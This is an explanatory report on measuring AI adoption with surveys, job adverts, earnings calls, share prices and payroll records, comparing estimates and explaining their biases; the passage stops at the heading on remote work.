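# Unconventional data sources for tracking AI adoption and misuse

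## What alternative data are, and what surveys say about AI use

Alternative data are data produced for one purpose and reused by someone else to measure something different. For example, a recruitment website gathers job adverts because employers pay it to, and an economist who counts how many of them mention AI is using them as alternative data. Governments and researchers now rely on such data to track *AI diffusion* (the spread of AI use across people, firms and countries) and the harm that comes with it. Official statistics on these subjects tend to arrive late, and on some questions there are none.

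Most alternative data serve as a *proxy*, an observable quantity that stands in for one that people can't observe. For example, outsiders can't count the people who use ChatGPT, but a web-analytics firm can estimate visits to its website. A proxy is most useful when it is also a *leading indicator*, meaning that it changes before the outcome of interest, early enough to act on. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their answers have been a leading indicator of actual use. The share of firms answering yes began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still on its old trend, and actual use sped up at the start of 2025. Nathan Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found the pattern by shifting the forecasts forward six months and comparing them with actual use.

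The *adoption rate* is the share of people or firms that use AI at all, and *intensity of use* is how much those users use it, measured in hours, messages or tokens (the units of text that AI models process, each about three quarters of an English word). If all ten people in an office ask a chatbot one question a month, the office has an adoption rate of 100% but a very low intensity of use.

The remaining terms concern error. *Selection bias* arises when the cases a source records differ from those it misses. For example, an online marketplace has no records of freelancers who find clients only by word of mouth. *Attribution* is the decision, by a victim, employer, analyst or program, that AI played a part in an event. A man who loses money to a caller who sounds like his daughter must decide whether he heard an AI clone or a human impersonator before anyone can log the case as AI fraud.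 The *denominator* is the total that turns a count into a rate. If reports of AI incidents double in the same year that AI use triples, reported incidents per use fall by a third.

Four questions apply to any source: who is missing from it, what it counts, who decides that AI was involved, and how soon it is published. They also apply to surveys, but surveys are the natural check on the other sources because the people who run them set out to measure AI use, choose whom to ask, and publish the wording of their questions.

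### Three surveys and three answers

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff note, compares three US surveys that give very different estimates of AI adoption.

| Survey | Who answers | What the question covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | About 20,000 firms every two weeks | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms, December 2025 |
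| Real-Time Population Survey (academic economists) | 5,000 to 6,000 adults aged 18 to 64, every quarter | Generative AI for the respondent's job | 41% of workers, November 2025 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | 1,032 business executives | Any of seven AI technologies at the firm | 78%, weighted by employment, November 2025 |

The Census Bureau's survey is by far the largest. The bureau splits 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm gets the form every twelve weeks for a year. About one firm in ten replies, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, uses some 117,000 replies from the winter of 2025–26. The survey covers only employers outside farming, so it misses self-employed people with no staff.

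The 78% figure is weighted by employment, so each firm's answer counts in proportion to the number of people it employs. It approximates the share of workers whose employer uses AI, whether or not the workers use it themselves.

A small example shows how all three figures can be right at once. In a hypothetical town with 200 workers, nine firms employ five people each and a tenth employs 155. If the large firm and one small firm use AI, the adoption rate is 20% of firms, but those two firms employ 160 people, or 80% of workers. If half of those 160 people use AI in their own work, that is 80 people, or 40% of all workers. These percentages are close to Allen's 18, 78 and 41.

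The real economy is just as lopsided. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms and employ about 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%. Large firms also use AI more. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it, against fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer. A rate that counts every firm equally therefore mostly reflects small firms. Surveys of workers and employment-weighted surveys give more weight to large ones.

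Allen thought that differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis were probably the biggest factor in the gap. A test by Census Bureau economists suggests that firm size plays a smaller role, at least in the gap between the two surveys of firms. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, they weighted their survey by employment, which raised the rate from 18% to 32% and closed 14 points of the 60-point gap. Removing the weights from the Atlanta Fed's survey lowers its figure only from 78% to 69%, although its sample still contains far more large firms than the Census sample.

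Much of the difference must therefore come from what the Atlanta Fed asked, which firms replied and who answered for them. Its list of seven technologies includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing as well as text generation, so a warehouse with a sorting robot but no chatbot can answer yes. The long list can't explain the whole difference, because 54% (again weighted by employment) reported using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which is still well above 32%. Allen also suggests that executives may know more about their firm than whoever fills in the Census form, where 10 to 11% of respondents ticked "do not know" in late 2025. Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency, though Allen has no direct evidence on how strong that pressure is. Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools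 at work, which seems right.

Two survey results are harder to reconcile. The Census economists also asked firms whether their workers used AI in work tasks, and 23% of firms said yes, or 41% weighted by employment. But 41% is also the share of workers who say they personally use generative AI at work. If both figures were exact, every employee of those firms would have to use AI and almost nobody elsewhere could. The worker survey can include government employees, whom the Census survey excludes, but this difference is hardly large enough to explain the discrepancy. Either some firms do not know that their staff use AI, or the online worker survey overstates use. Some evidence supports the first explanation. The Census team found firms where workers used AI without any formal adoption by the business, and early workplace surveys found staff using it without management's knowledge or approval.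 Allen doubts that such "shadow AI" still accounts for much of the difference, given how many executives now report adoption.

### What a change of wording did

From September 2023 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A plumbing company that wrote its adverts with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. A firm that used AI to sort its accounts or think up new products, two cases that Goldschlag lists, could also answer no. In November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from 10% to 17%.

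Hardly any of that rise was new use. Roughly the same firms were now reporting AI use in marketing, administration and finance. The effect also varied by industry. Allen found that the measured rate rose by 159% in manufacturing, against 47% in professional services such as law and consulting, where the product is paperwork and analysis. That difference would make sense if the old wording led firms to think of the factory floor.

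European data show what the old question left out. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey that asks firms whether they use any of eight specific AI technologies for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that only about 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales and 31% in organising business processes. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. If the same ratio held in the United States, where 7% of firms used AI in production in early 2025, about 34% would have been using it for any purpose.

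The reworded question produced half that rate. The shortfall is larger if one starts from the 10% of October 2025, which would predict about 45%. Part of the difference may come from the form of the question, since a firm that reads a list of eight named technologies is more likely to recognise something it uses than a firm asked one general question with a few examples. Two Census supplements with longer lists did find higher rates. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat does, makes little difference.

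In several early papers, researchers took the low Census figures as a sign that AI was spreading slowly among firms, and asked why workers had adopted it so much faster than their employers. The St. Louis Fed economists call that gap mostly illusory. The old Census question surely exaggerated it, but the claim that it is mostly illusory depends on the 34% projection, which responses to the bureau's new question have not confirmed.

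The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026 because of a presidential order, not for any statistical reason. The form now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, a post by a software developer (Willison, 2026). The examples also changed. The share of firms answering yes barely moved, from 24.6% in the last survey before the change to 24.2% and then 25.0%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that relays the Census series. "Do not know" answers rose to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

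About seven points of the rise from 10% in September 2025 to 25% in November 2026 are therefore due to rewording rather than growth. Under a single wording, the rate still rose considerably, from 17.3% to 24.6% in less than a year.

### How many workers use AI, and how much

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming ask about generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey and publish the results through Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. In August 2026, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for some purpose, and 40.5% of workers used it for their job. The figure for work was almost the same in November 2025.

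Other surveys of workers give different results. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that half had used AI at work at least once in the year, as Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) reported. Only 28% used it daily or weekly. The surveys also differ on whether use is rising. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab comparison, updated in November 2026, shows use rising towards 50% in the surveys by Gallup and Bick's team but falling in one by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues. The August reading from Bick's team makes the rise look less certain.

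Survey results are more consistent on how much people use AI, and they show low use. According to Allen, 41% of workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, 35% had used it in the previous week and 12% used it every day. By August 2026 it took up 5.3% of all working hours, or roughly an eighth of users' working time if they work about as many hours as everyone else. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI and more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Adoption can therefore be close to 70% while use remains very low. Allen names the number of tokens that users consume as one gap in what is known about intensity, and no survey respondent could report that number.

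All of these figures also depend on respondents recognising AI when they use it. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, points out that specialised software often has AI built in without the user's knowledge, so surveys may understate how far the technology has spread. What people think of as AI also changes over time, so the meaning of a survey question can change even if its wording doesn't.

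### Why official figures come late

The Annual Business Survey is the Census Bureau's most thorough source on firms and technology, with a sample of 300,000 to 850,000 businesses and a form long enough for detailed questions. However, its results are about two years old when they are published. Goldschlag gives the example of the 2023 survey, which asked about AI use from 2020 to 2022 and was released in the autumn of 2024. The period it covered ended about a month after ChatGPT launched. Its estimate that about 6% of firms used AI fairly described that period but was out of date by the time it was published. The bureau also does not ask about AI every year.

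A newer survey, the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, has a similar lag. The bureau's release of 24 November 2026, which Newsroom America carried, describes the economy of 2024. The bureau planned to add a question about firms' AI spending to the 2025 round, and at the same pace the answers would come out in late 2027. The monthly Current Population Survey of households is quick, but it has no questions about AI, so economists who use it to study AI have to estimate how much of the work in people's occupations AI could do.

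The fortnightly Census survey is the exception, since the bureau publishes results less than a month after the period they describe. That speed limits the detail, because so few firms reply in any two weeks that the bureau withholds about 28% of state-level figures to protect respondents' confidentiality, and sector estimates carry standard errors of one to three percentage points. The survey has no figures for a single occupation, city or week. None of these surveys measures fraud or other misuse, so researchers have no comparable figure for misuse to check the alternative data against.

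## Job adverts that mention AI

The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey gives no figures for single occupations. Job adverts can supply them, because employers publish huge numbers of adverts online, each with a date, a job title and a place of work. Employers who want staff able to use AI often say so in their adverts, so economists use the number of adverts that mention AI as a proxy for adoption. Most of the published figures come from Lightcast, which sells labour-market data, and from the recruitment websites Indeed and SEEK. SEEK is Australian and also runs sites in Asia.

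### From advert to percentage

According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, the company has collected adverts from more than 220,000 job boards, company websites and other sources, and writes a separate scraper for each site. Employers often post the same job in several places, so Lightcast removes duplicates in two steps. Each scraper skips adverts it has already collected from its own site, and Lightcast then compares job title, company and location to find the same advert on different sites. Lightcast says these steps remove up to 80% of what the scrapers collect.

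Employers post jobs on Indeed directly, and Indeed also gathers adverts from company career pages and from the software employers use to manage applications, according to its research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab. SEEK counts the adverts on its own sites.

The companies then use lists of terms to decide which adverts concern AI. Magrini (2025) writes in *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*, an article for Lightcast, that the company has a list of over 350 AI skills and counts an advert as an "AI job" if it mentions at least one. The list includes AI ethics and governance as well as technical skills, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). Indeed's list had 591 keywords in Indeed Hiring Lab's study of what AI mentions mean. Its AI terms include "data science", so an advert for a conventional statistician can count.

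The Australian Treasury (2024) used a stricter test, classifying an advert as an AI job only if it contained one specific AI skill or at least two generic ones. It called this method "somewhat conservative" because it misses AI jobs whose adverts never name the skills. Even a short list of search terms can produce false matches. Indeed Hiring Lab had to leave Italy out of its count of job titles containing "AI" because "ai" is an ordinary Italian word meaning "to the" or "at the".

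The lists also need updating because the vocabulary changes. Lightcast data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) show that the share of American AI adverts mentioning ChatGPT or chatbots fell between 2024 and 2025, while mentions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over several steps) rose steeply. A list drawn up in 2022 would have missed much of that demand. Lightcast revises its list every year and updates the tags on its stored adverts every four weeks, so past figures change. Stanford HAI warns that its historical counts may differ from those in earlier editions, so figures for two years are comparable only if they come from the same edition.

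Finally, analysts divide the number of AI adverts by the total number of adverts, or the number of firms with at least one AI advert by the total number of firms that advertise.

### Recent readings

Indeed's AI Tracker, a seven-day average of the share of job adverts that mention AI, reached 4.2% in the United States in December 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 45% of adverts in data and analytics mentioned AI, compared with 15% in marketing, 9% in human resources and 6% in accounting. The overall share was nearly 5% by the end of February 2026 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). Stanford HAI's figure from Lightcast data is lower, at 2.6% of American adverts for 2025 as a whole, with 13.2% in the information sector and under 0.5% in administrative support and waste management.

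In Australia, SEEK's count of adverts mentioning AI skills rose 72.6% in the year to October 2026, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. Those adverts were still only 2.6% of the total. The total fell by 6.4% over the same year, so the AI share must have grown by about 84%, from roughly 1.4%. In Malaysia, where SEEK runs the site Jobstreet, the number of adverts with at least one AI term rose more than tenfold between January 2024 and October 2026, according to Zulkifli (2026), in *Iklan jawatan berkaitan AI di Malaysia melonjak lebih 10 kali ganda*. Growth rates like these are easy to reach from a small base and are a poor guide to how common AI is.

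The share of adverts that mention AI can also reach a record when their number does not. At the end of 2025, Indeed had fewer American adverts mentioning AI than at the peak in early 2022, but their share was the highest ever because employers were posting fewer other adverts.

The definition of an AI job advert matters more than any of this. Four organisations have published the AI share of job adverts in Australia for about the same period. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) and Stanford HAI both used Lightcast data for 2025, but PwC's figure is about a quarter higher.

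| Source | Period | What it counts | Share of Australian adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, Lightcast data | 2025 | Adverts requiring AI skills | 1.78% |
| PwC, Lightcast data | 2025 | Adverts requiring AI skills | 2.2% |
| SEEK | March 2026 | Adverts on SEEK that refer to AI | Under 2% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | February 2026 | Adverts on Indeed with any AI keyword in the description | 6.2% |

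Indeed's share is more than three times SEEK's. The two sites carry different adverts, but much of the difference probably comes from what Indeed's keywords match, including adverts from employers who use AI in recruitment or boast about it. One company's figure for one country is therefore not comparable with another company's figure for a different country.

### Why 6% of firms and not 18%

Indeed Hiring Lab calculated that in November 2025, 5.7% of American firms had at least one advert on Indeed that mentioned AI, up from about 2% in 2018. The Census survey found 18% of firms using AI a month later. The Census Bureau asks about AI use in any business function, so a dental practice whose receptionist drafts letters with a chatbot can answer yes. Indeed's measure would count that practice only if it also had a vacancy and mentioned AI in the advert.

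The denominators also differ, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Indeed leaves out firms with no adverts, which are likely to be small and, according to the Census evidence, less likely to use AI. Including them would lower its rate further.

Job adverts, like survey responses, are statements by firms, and they are written to attract applicants. Hiring Lab's data also cover only firms that advertise online. Hiring Lab therefore overstates its data's advantage over the Census Bureau's survey when it argues that the data show what the "universe of firms" is doing, while the survey records only what a sample of firms say they do.

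The firm measure also overstates interest in AI among firms that post many adverts, which affects the most striking result in the same study. Among the 1% of firms with the most adverts, 49.9% mentioned AI in at least one, against 1.3% of firms in the bottom third. Part of that difference arises because firms with more adverts have more chances to mention AI. If every advert had the same 4.2% chance of mentioning AI, a firm with one advert would count as an adopter 4.2% of the time, a firm with 16 adverts about half the time and a firm with 100 adverts almost always. Real mentions cluster in certain firms, so the effect is weaker than in this example.

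Measuring the share of each group's adverts that mention AI avoids this problem. In Hiring Lab's Australian study, 6.0% of adverts from the top 1% of employers mentioned AI, against just over 3% in the bottom two fifths. That is a ratio of about two to one, compared with 38 to one for the American adopter rates. Although the countries differ, the contrast is large enough to suggest that the "at least one advert" rule exaggerates the lead of big employers. In the Census survey, too, the largest firms are only about twice as likely as the smallest to use AI.

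### What a mention can mean

Hiring Lab examined what employers meant by AI in several hundred thousand American adverts published between July 2024 and June 2025. It extracted the words around each AI keyword, used software to group similar passages into 27 themes, merged these into five categories and assigned each advert to one. About 52% of the adverts concerned building AI or using it directly. Another 14% mentioned AI as a tool for recruiting, and roughly a quarter fitted no theme, often because the employer wrote only something like "we are an AI-first company".

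If the same proportions held in December 2025, Indeed's figure would fall from 4.2% to about 2.2% when counting only adverts for jobs that clearly involve AI. That is close to the Lightcast figure for 2025, but the match may be a coincidence, since some of the vague adverts surely concern real AI work.

The mix of AI mentions varies by occupation. In food preparation, 95% of mentions concerned recruitment tools, such as a text-messaging service that takes applications. A restaurant chain with such a service uses AI but its cooks do not, so a table of AI mentions by occupation would make it look as if cooks use AI. For nurses and medical technicians, around 70% of mentions concerned recruitment tools, which may be too high because the researchers merged some mentions of patient care into the recruitment category.

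A law in Ontario shows how much recruitment disclosures alone can raise the share of job adverts that mention AI. Since 1 January 2026, employers there with at least 25 staff have had to disclose in public job adverts whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario* (2026) identifies the law as the Working for Workers Four Act. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of Ontario adverts mentioning AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026, with increases in all 48 occupations it tracks. In the rest of Canada, where the law doesn't apply, the share rose from 4% to 12%, partly because large retailers began using the same disclosures in other provinces. The average for nine other advanced economies was 7% in May and rising only gradually.

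An analyst who didn't know about Ontario's disclosure law would have concluded that demand for AI skills there had tripled in seven months. Hiring Lab now treats its Ontario figure as mainly a measure of AI in recruitment. Adverts had previously understated employers' use of AI, because many of these employers must have been using it to sort applicants before the law made them disclose it. Employers elsewhere presumably still use AI this way without mentioning it in their adverts.

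Searching only job titles for AI avoids most of the boilerplate, since employers rarely put AI in a title by accident. Hiring Lab found that in early 2026, 822 standardised American job titles, or 8.3% of the total, had at least five adverts a quarter with AI in the employer's own heading. However, some of these adverts are for people to train AI, including language specialists, voice-recording contractors and experts who write or review training data. They reflect spending by AI developers, so a rise in them would not mean that translators or voice actors had begun to use AI in their usual work. Other titles use AI as a selling point, such as "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included".

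### Hiring and use

Even if read perfectly, job adverts show only what employers ask of new hires. A company that gives all its staff a chatbot and a day's training may never mention AI in an advert. Magrini lists this kind of internal retraining among the things that adverts miss, along with skills so common that employers no longer name them. If AI skills become as common as sending email, which few adverts for office jobs now ask for, the share of adverts mentioning AI could level off or fall while use keeps rising.

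For generative AI, job adverts were a lagging indicator when an early signal would have been most useful. The share of American adverts mentioning AI peaked in early 2022, then fell, and began to climb again only in mid-2023, more than six months after ChatGPT's release. SEEK reports that its AI share also declined in late 2022, and Indeed's Australian share stayed roughly flat until 2025. Until 2022, firms that wanted AI mostly needed to hire people who could build it, and technology hiring was shrinking just as chatbots arrived that anyone could use without a specialist. Job seekers reacted sooner, with searches for AI roles on Indeed beginning to rise in late 2022.

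Some adverts lead to no hire. Lightcast describes adverts as a measure of "recruitment marketing" and warns that they are not the same as vacancies. An employer may leave an advert online to collect CVs, or use one advert to fill ten posts.

Adverts also leave out jobs that employers fill by word of mouth or with a card in the window, which small firms are more likely to do. Advert totals match official vacancy statistics fairly well. Indeed's data correlate strongly with public figures, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2024). *How well do online job postings match national sources*, an OECD paper, compared Lightcast's data with official vacancies in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, and found that they matched considerably better by region than by occupation or industry. This is a problem for tracking AI, because most published breakdowns of AI adverts are by occupation or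 industry. These comparisons cover adverts in general and do not test whether adverts are correctly labelled as AI-related.

### The check against earnings calls

*Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) examines whether firms that hired more remote workers during the pandemic later adopted more generative AI. It measures adoption by the share of a firm's full-time job adverts that mention generative AI, as tagged by Lightcast. The paper estimates that 10 percentage points more remote hiring in 2021–22 raised that share in 2023–24 by 0.4 points across firms, and by 0.7 points across occupations within the same firm. The within-firm comparison would be hard to make with surveys, which rarely ask firms about each occupation separately.

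Schubert checked the measure against earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies discuss results with investors. Schubert used keywords to find passages that might concern generative AI, then ran them through a language model. The model discarded passages about products for customers or market trends and classified the rest by whether they showed that the firm itself was adopting the technology. It then reviewed its classifications, downgrading vague claims and checking that its quotations appeared in the transcript. Schubert also labelled a sample of 25 passages per technology and year by hand and used the errors to refine the model's instructions.

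Across broad industries, Schubert compared the share of firms whose calls showed adoption in 2024 with the share that had at least one advert mentioning generative AI in the year to September 2024. Differences in one share account for 45% of the variation in the other (the R²), a correlation of about 0.67, so industries where executives report using generative AI tend to be those where employers advertise for it. This supports using adverts to rank industries, since the two sources use different data and different methods of classification.

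The check doesn't show that the level of either measure is accurate. Multiplying every figure in one series by three leaves R² unchanged, so adverts could miss two thirds of adopters in every industry and still produce the same result. Schubert acknowledges that the language model may be too strict or too lenient about levels. The check also can't show that adverts identify the right firms. If half the banks advertised for AI skills and the other half described their AI projects to investors, the shares for banking would match perfectly even though no bank was in both groups.

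Earnings calls come from listed companies, so their agreement with job adverts is not evidence about small private firms, where the gap between adverts and surveys matters most. Companies may also mention AI to impress applicants and investors, so an industry prone to hype would score high on both measures. Schubert uses the correlation to validate the adverts in one part of the paper and the earnings-call labels in another, but neither measures AI use directly.

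Schubert compares firms' job adverts with their exposure to generative AI, meaning how many of the tasks in their occupations the technology could help with. More exposed firms mention generative AI more often in adverts, and the pattern holds across all ten exposure groups. However, exposure only predicts where AI could be useful. A stricter test would compare each firm's adverts with its own survey answers about what its staff do.

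## Hiring and payroll records as signs that AI is replacing workers

Researchers who track AI adoption look for job adverts that mention AI. To study whether AI is replacing workers, some economists instead count all of a firm's adverts and check whether the total falls. Others use payroll records, which show how many people a firm employs. Firms cut hiring for many reasons, and neither source records the reason, so it is hard to tell whether AI caused a fall.

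### Share prices, tokens and adverts

In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) asked whether companies more exposed to AI agents later advertise fewer jobs. They had no record of which companies use agents, so they estimated each company's exposure from its share price.

Borri and colleagues first measured how fast the use of AI agents was growing. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes its users' requests to more than 400 AI models and records whether a model ended its response by calling an outside tool, for example to run code or query a database. They counted the tokens in those responses as agentic and calculated how much the total grew each week.

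They then estimated how closely each listed company's share price followed that growth. For each company they fitted this equation to 26 weeks of data:

*r* = *a* + *b* × *F* + *c* × *m* + *e*

Here *r* is the return on the company's shares in a given week, *F* is that week's growth in agentic tokens, *m* is the return on the whole stock market, *a* is a constant and *e* is the part the equation leaves unexplained. Including *m* stops a general rise in share prices from looking like a reaction to AI. The key number is *b*, which the economists call the agentic beta. If a retailer's shares tend to beat the market in weeks when agentic use jumps, its *b* is positive. Health companies' shares tended to lag in those weeks, so their average *b* is negative. The economists repeated the calculation every month and expressed each company's *b* in standard deviations, where one standard deviation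 is the typical distance between a company's *b* and the average.

In the last step, Borri and colleagues took Lightcast's 194 million American job adverts from January 2022 to July 2026 and matched the employers, including subsidiaries, to listed parent companies. Dropping companies that averaged fewer than eight adverts a month in 2024 left 1,784 companies with 34.8 million adverts. The researchers then compared each company's average monthly adverts over the latest three months with its average over the next three, six or nine, and tested whether growth was slower at companies with a higher *b*. They adjusted for the month, the industry and nine company characteristics, such as size and profitability.

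A company one standard deviation more exposed to AI agents than average had 2.11% lower growth in job adverts over six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. Growth was also 0.87% lower over three months, but that difference could easily be chance. The economists estimated the effect of exposure to AI use in general in the same way, and found no clear effect once they included exposure to agents.

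A company's changing prospects could move both its share price and its hiring, so the link might have nothing to do with agents. Borri and colleagues therefore ran a second test around the 29 September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, a new version of Anthropic's coding agent, using each company's exposure from three days earlier. From January 2024 until the release, job advertising at more exposed companies did not move in a clearly different way from job advertising elsewhere. After the release, it was lower in every month to June 2026.

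| Months of adverts after the starting point | Lower growth per standard deviation, all starting months | Lower growth per standard deviation, after Claude Code 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87% (could be chance) | 3.38% (weak evidence) |
| 6 | 2.11% | 4.73% |
| 9 | 3.20% | 4.33% |

The two columns largely measure the same fall in job adverts in late 2025 and early 2026. This is because OpenRouter's agentic data begin in January 2025, and the nine-month estimate uses 6,813 monthly observations, or about four starting months per company.

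The fall was concentrated in non-senior jobs. After controlling for exposure to AI in general, adverts for non-senior jobs grew 4.54% less per standard deviation over the six months after the release, while the figure for senior jobs was 0.39%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result is better described as senior jobs being spared than as beginners being hit hardest, because non-senior adverts are about nine tenths of the total and adverts with junior titles did not fall by clearly more than the rest.

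The effect is small for any one company. The average company in the sample published 334 adverts a month, or 2,006 over six months. The economists calculated that one standard deviation of exposure meant about 82 fewer adverts over those six months. Exposure alone explains less than 1% of the differences between companies in how their adverts changed after the release.

### How far to trust the share-price measure

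High "exposure" here means that a company's shares rise when agentic use speeds up (a high *b*), so investors seem to think agents are good for it. A company that was losing customers to AI should have a negative *b*. Among the 25% of companies with the highest *b*, job adverts fell by about 6% in the six months after the release, while among the 25% with the lowest they rose by about 1%. This is consistent with companies profiting from agents by hiring fewer people, but not with AI ruining companies and harming their staff as a result.

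Borri and colleagues checked their measure against companies' later regulatory filings. A company one standard deviation more exposed was 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in its filings over the next six months, compared with an average likelihood of 5.5%. This gives some support for the measure, but a company that sells agents would mention them too.

There are also reasons for doubt in the detail of the results:

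- High technology and telecoms showed no clear effect, although programmers were the obvious early users of Claude Code.
- After the release, the estimated fall for production, transport and warehouse jobs (2.80%) was slightly larger than the fall for managers and professionals (2.27%). A coding agent can't load a lorry.
- Scores of how much of each occupation's work AI could do, which other economists rely on, did not reliably predict which companies cut their adverts.

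Something else that slowed hiring at the same companies could also explain the first two results. Each *b* comes from only 26 weekly observations, which for the Claude Code test ran from 31 March to late September 2025. Share prices swung sharply in April during the turmoil over American tariffs, so a company's sensitivity to tariffs could have raised or lowered its *b*. Adjusting for industry removes part of this problem, and the main results held when the economists used windows of 20 to 34 weeks, but the tests can't rule out a tariff effect.

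The study covers only listed companies, whose adverts are about 18% of Lightcast's American total, so it excludes small private employers. OpenRouter carries about 2% of the world's AI tokens. Adverts also don't correspond directly to hires. According to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the number of adverts per outside hire has risen for six years. That ratio could also fall, and a company that stopped posting speculative adverts would seem to be hiring less when it was not.

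### Young workers in payroll records

Payroll records avoid that last problem. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could speed up.

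The paper found no widespread job losses across all ages. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations and 6% overall. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The paper's headline figure of 19% compares these two changes. If 100 young people had worked in each set of occupations at the start, there would now be 89 in one and 110 in the other, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

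The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs also left them less often than before, whereas a wave of layoffs would have increased departures. According to ProMarket, Swedish employers with high AI exposure have also cut their hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds, while departures changed only about a quarter as much. Sweden's restrictions on dismissals may explain some of that, but American employers can lay people off much more freely.

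The paper's best evidence that AI is responsible comes from Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models. The data separate conversations in which users hand over a whole task from those in which they work on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of whole-task use in their occupation, but had no clear relationship with collaborative use. Pandemic schooling or high interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

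*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) covers firms that had adopted AI, whereas the payroll study covers occupations that AI might affect. It uses résumé data on 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms, and counts a firm as an adopter if it advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its operations. Junior employment at adopting firms fell sharply relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. According to *AI Economic Indicators* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), the adopters also removed from their adverts for junior staff the tasks that AI can do.

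Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, identifies adopters in the same way but gets a different result. By its count, adopting firms increased their headcount 27% more than other firms did. Senior headcount grew 31% more than at other firms, and junior headcount grew 6% more.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI. A firm that is expanding quickly hires many kinds of workers, including AI specialists. If its junior headcount would have grown by 20% without AI but grew by 6%, one analyst could report a loss and another a gain from the same records. The answer depends on how well researchers can estimate what the firm would have done without AI, which nobody can observe.

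### Testing the other explanations

If AI caused the fall in junior hiring, the fall should be larger at firms that use AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested this in Denmark by linking surveys on AI adoption to official employment records. According to the Stanford lab, they found the same pattern by age as in the United States, but employment changes at a firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged its staff to use AI. They had earlier estimated that AI had little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

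This is the most direct evidence against AI as the cause, though encouragement is a weak measure of use, since staff can use a chatbot without any. Revelio Labs suggests that employers may instead cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do, before they have adopted it. That may well be true of some employers, but it makes the theory very hard to disprove, because a fall in hiring would then count as an effect of AI whether or not the firm used any.

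Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other possible causes by comparing workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed fifth, adjusting for one difference between occupations at a time.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth since November 2022 | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | ±8 |
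| Remote work | 15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 points | ±11 |

#### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates usually slow hiring. But the occupations that high rates hurt most, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and adjusting for sensitivity to rates leaves the gap almost unchanged. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The gap also remains when the economists leave out technology firms, which hired heavily in the pandemic and then cut back.

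#### Remote work

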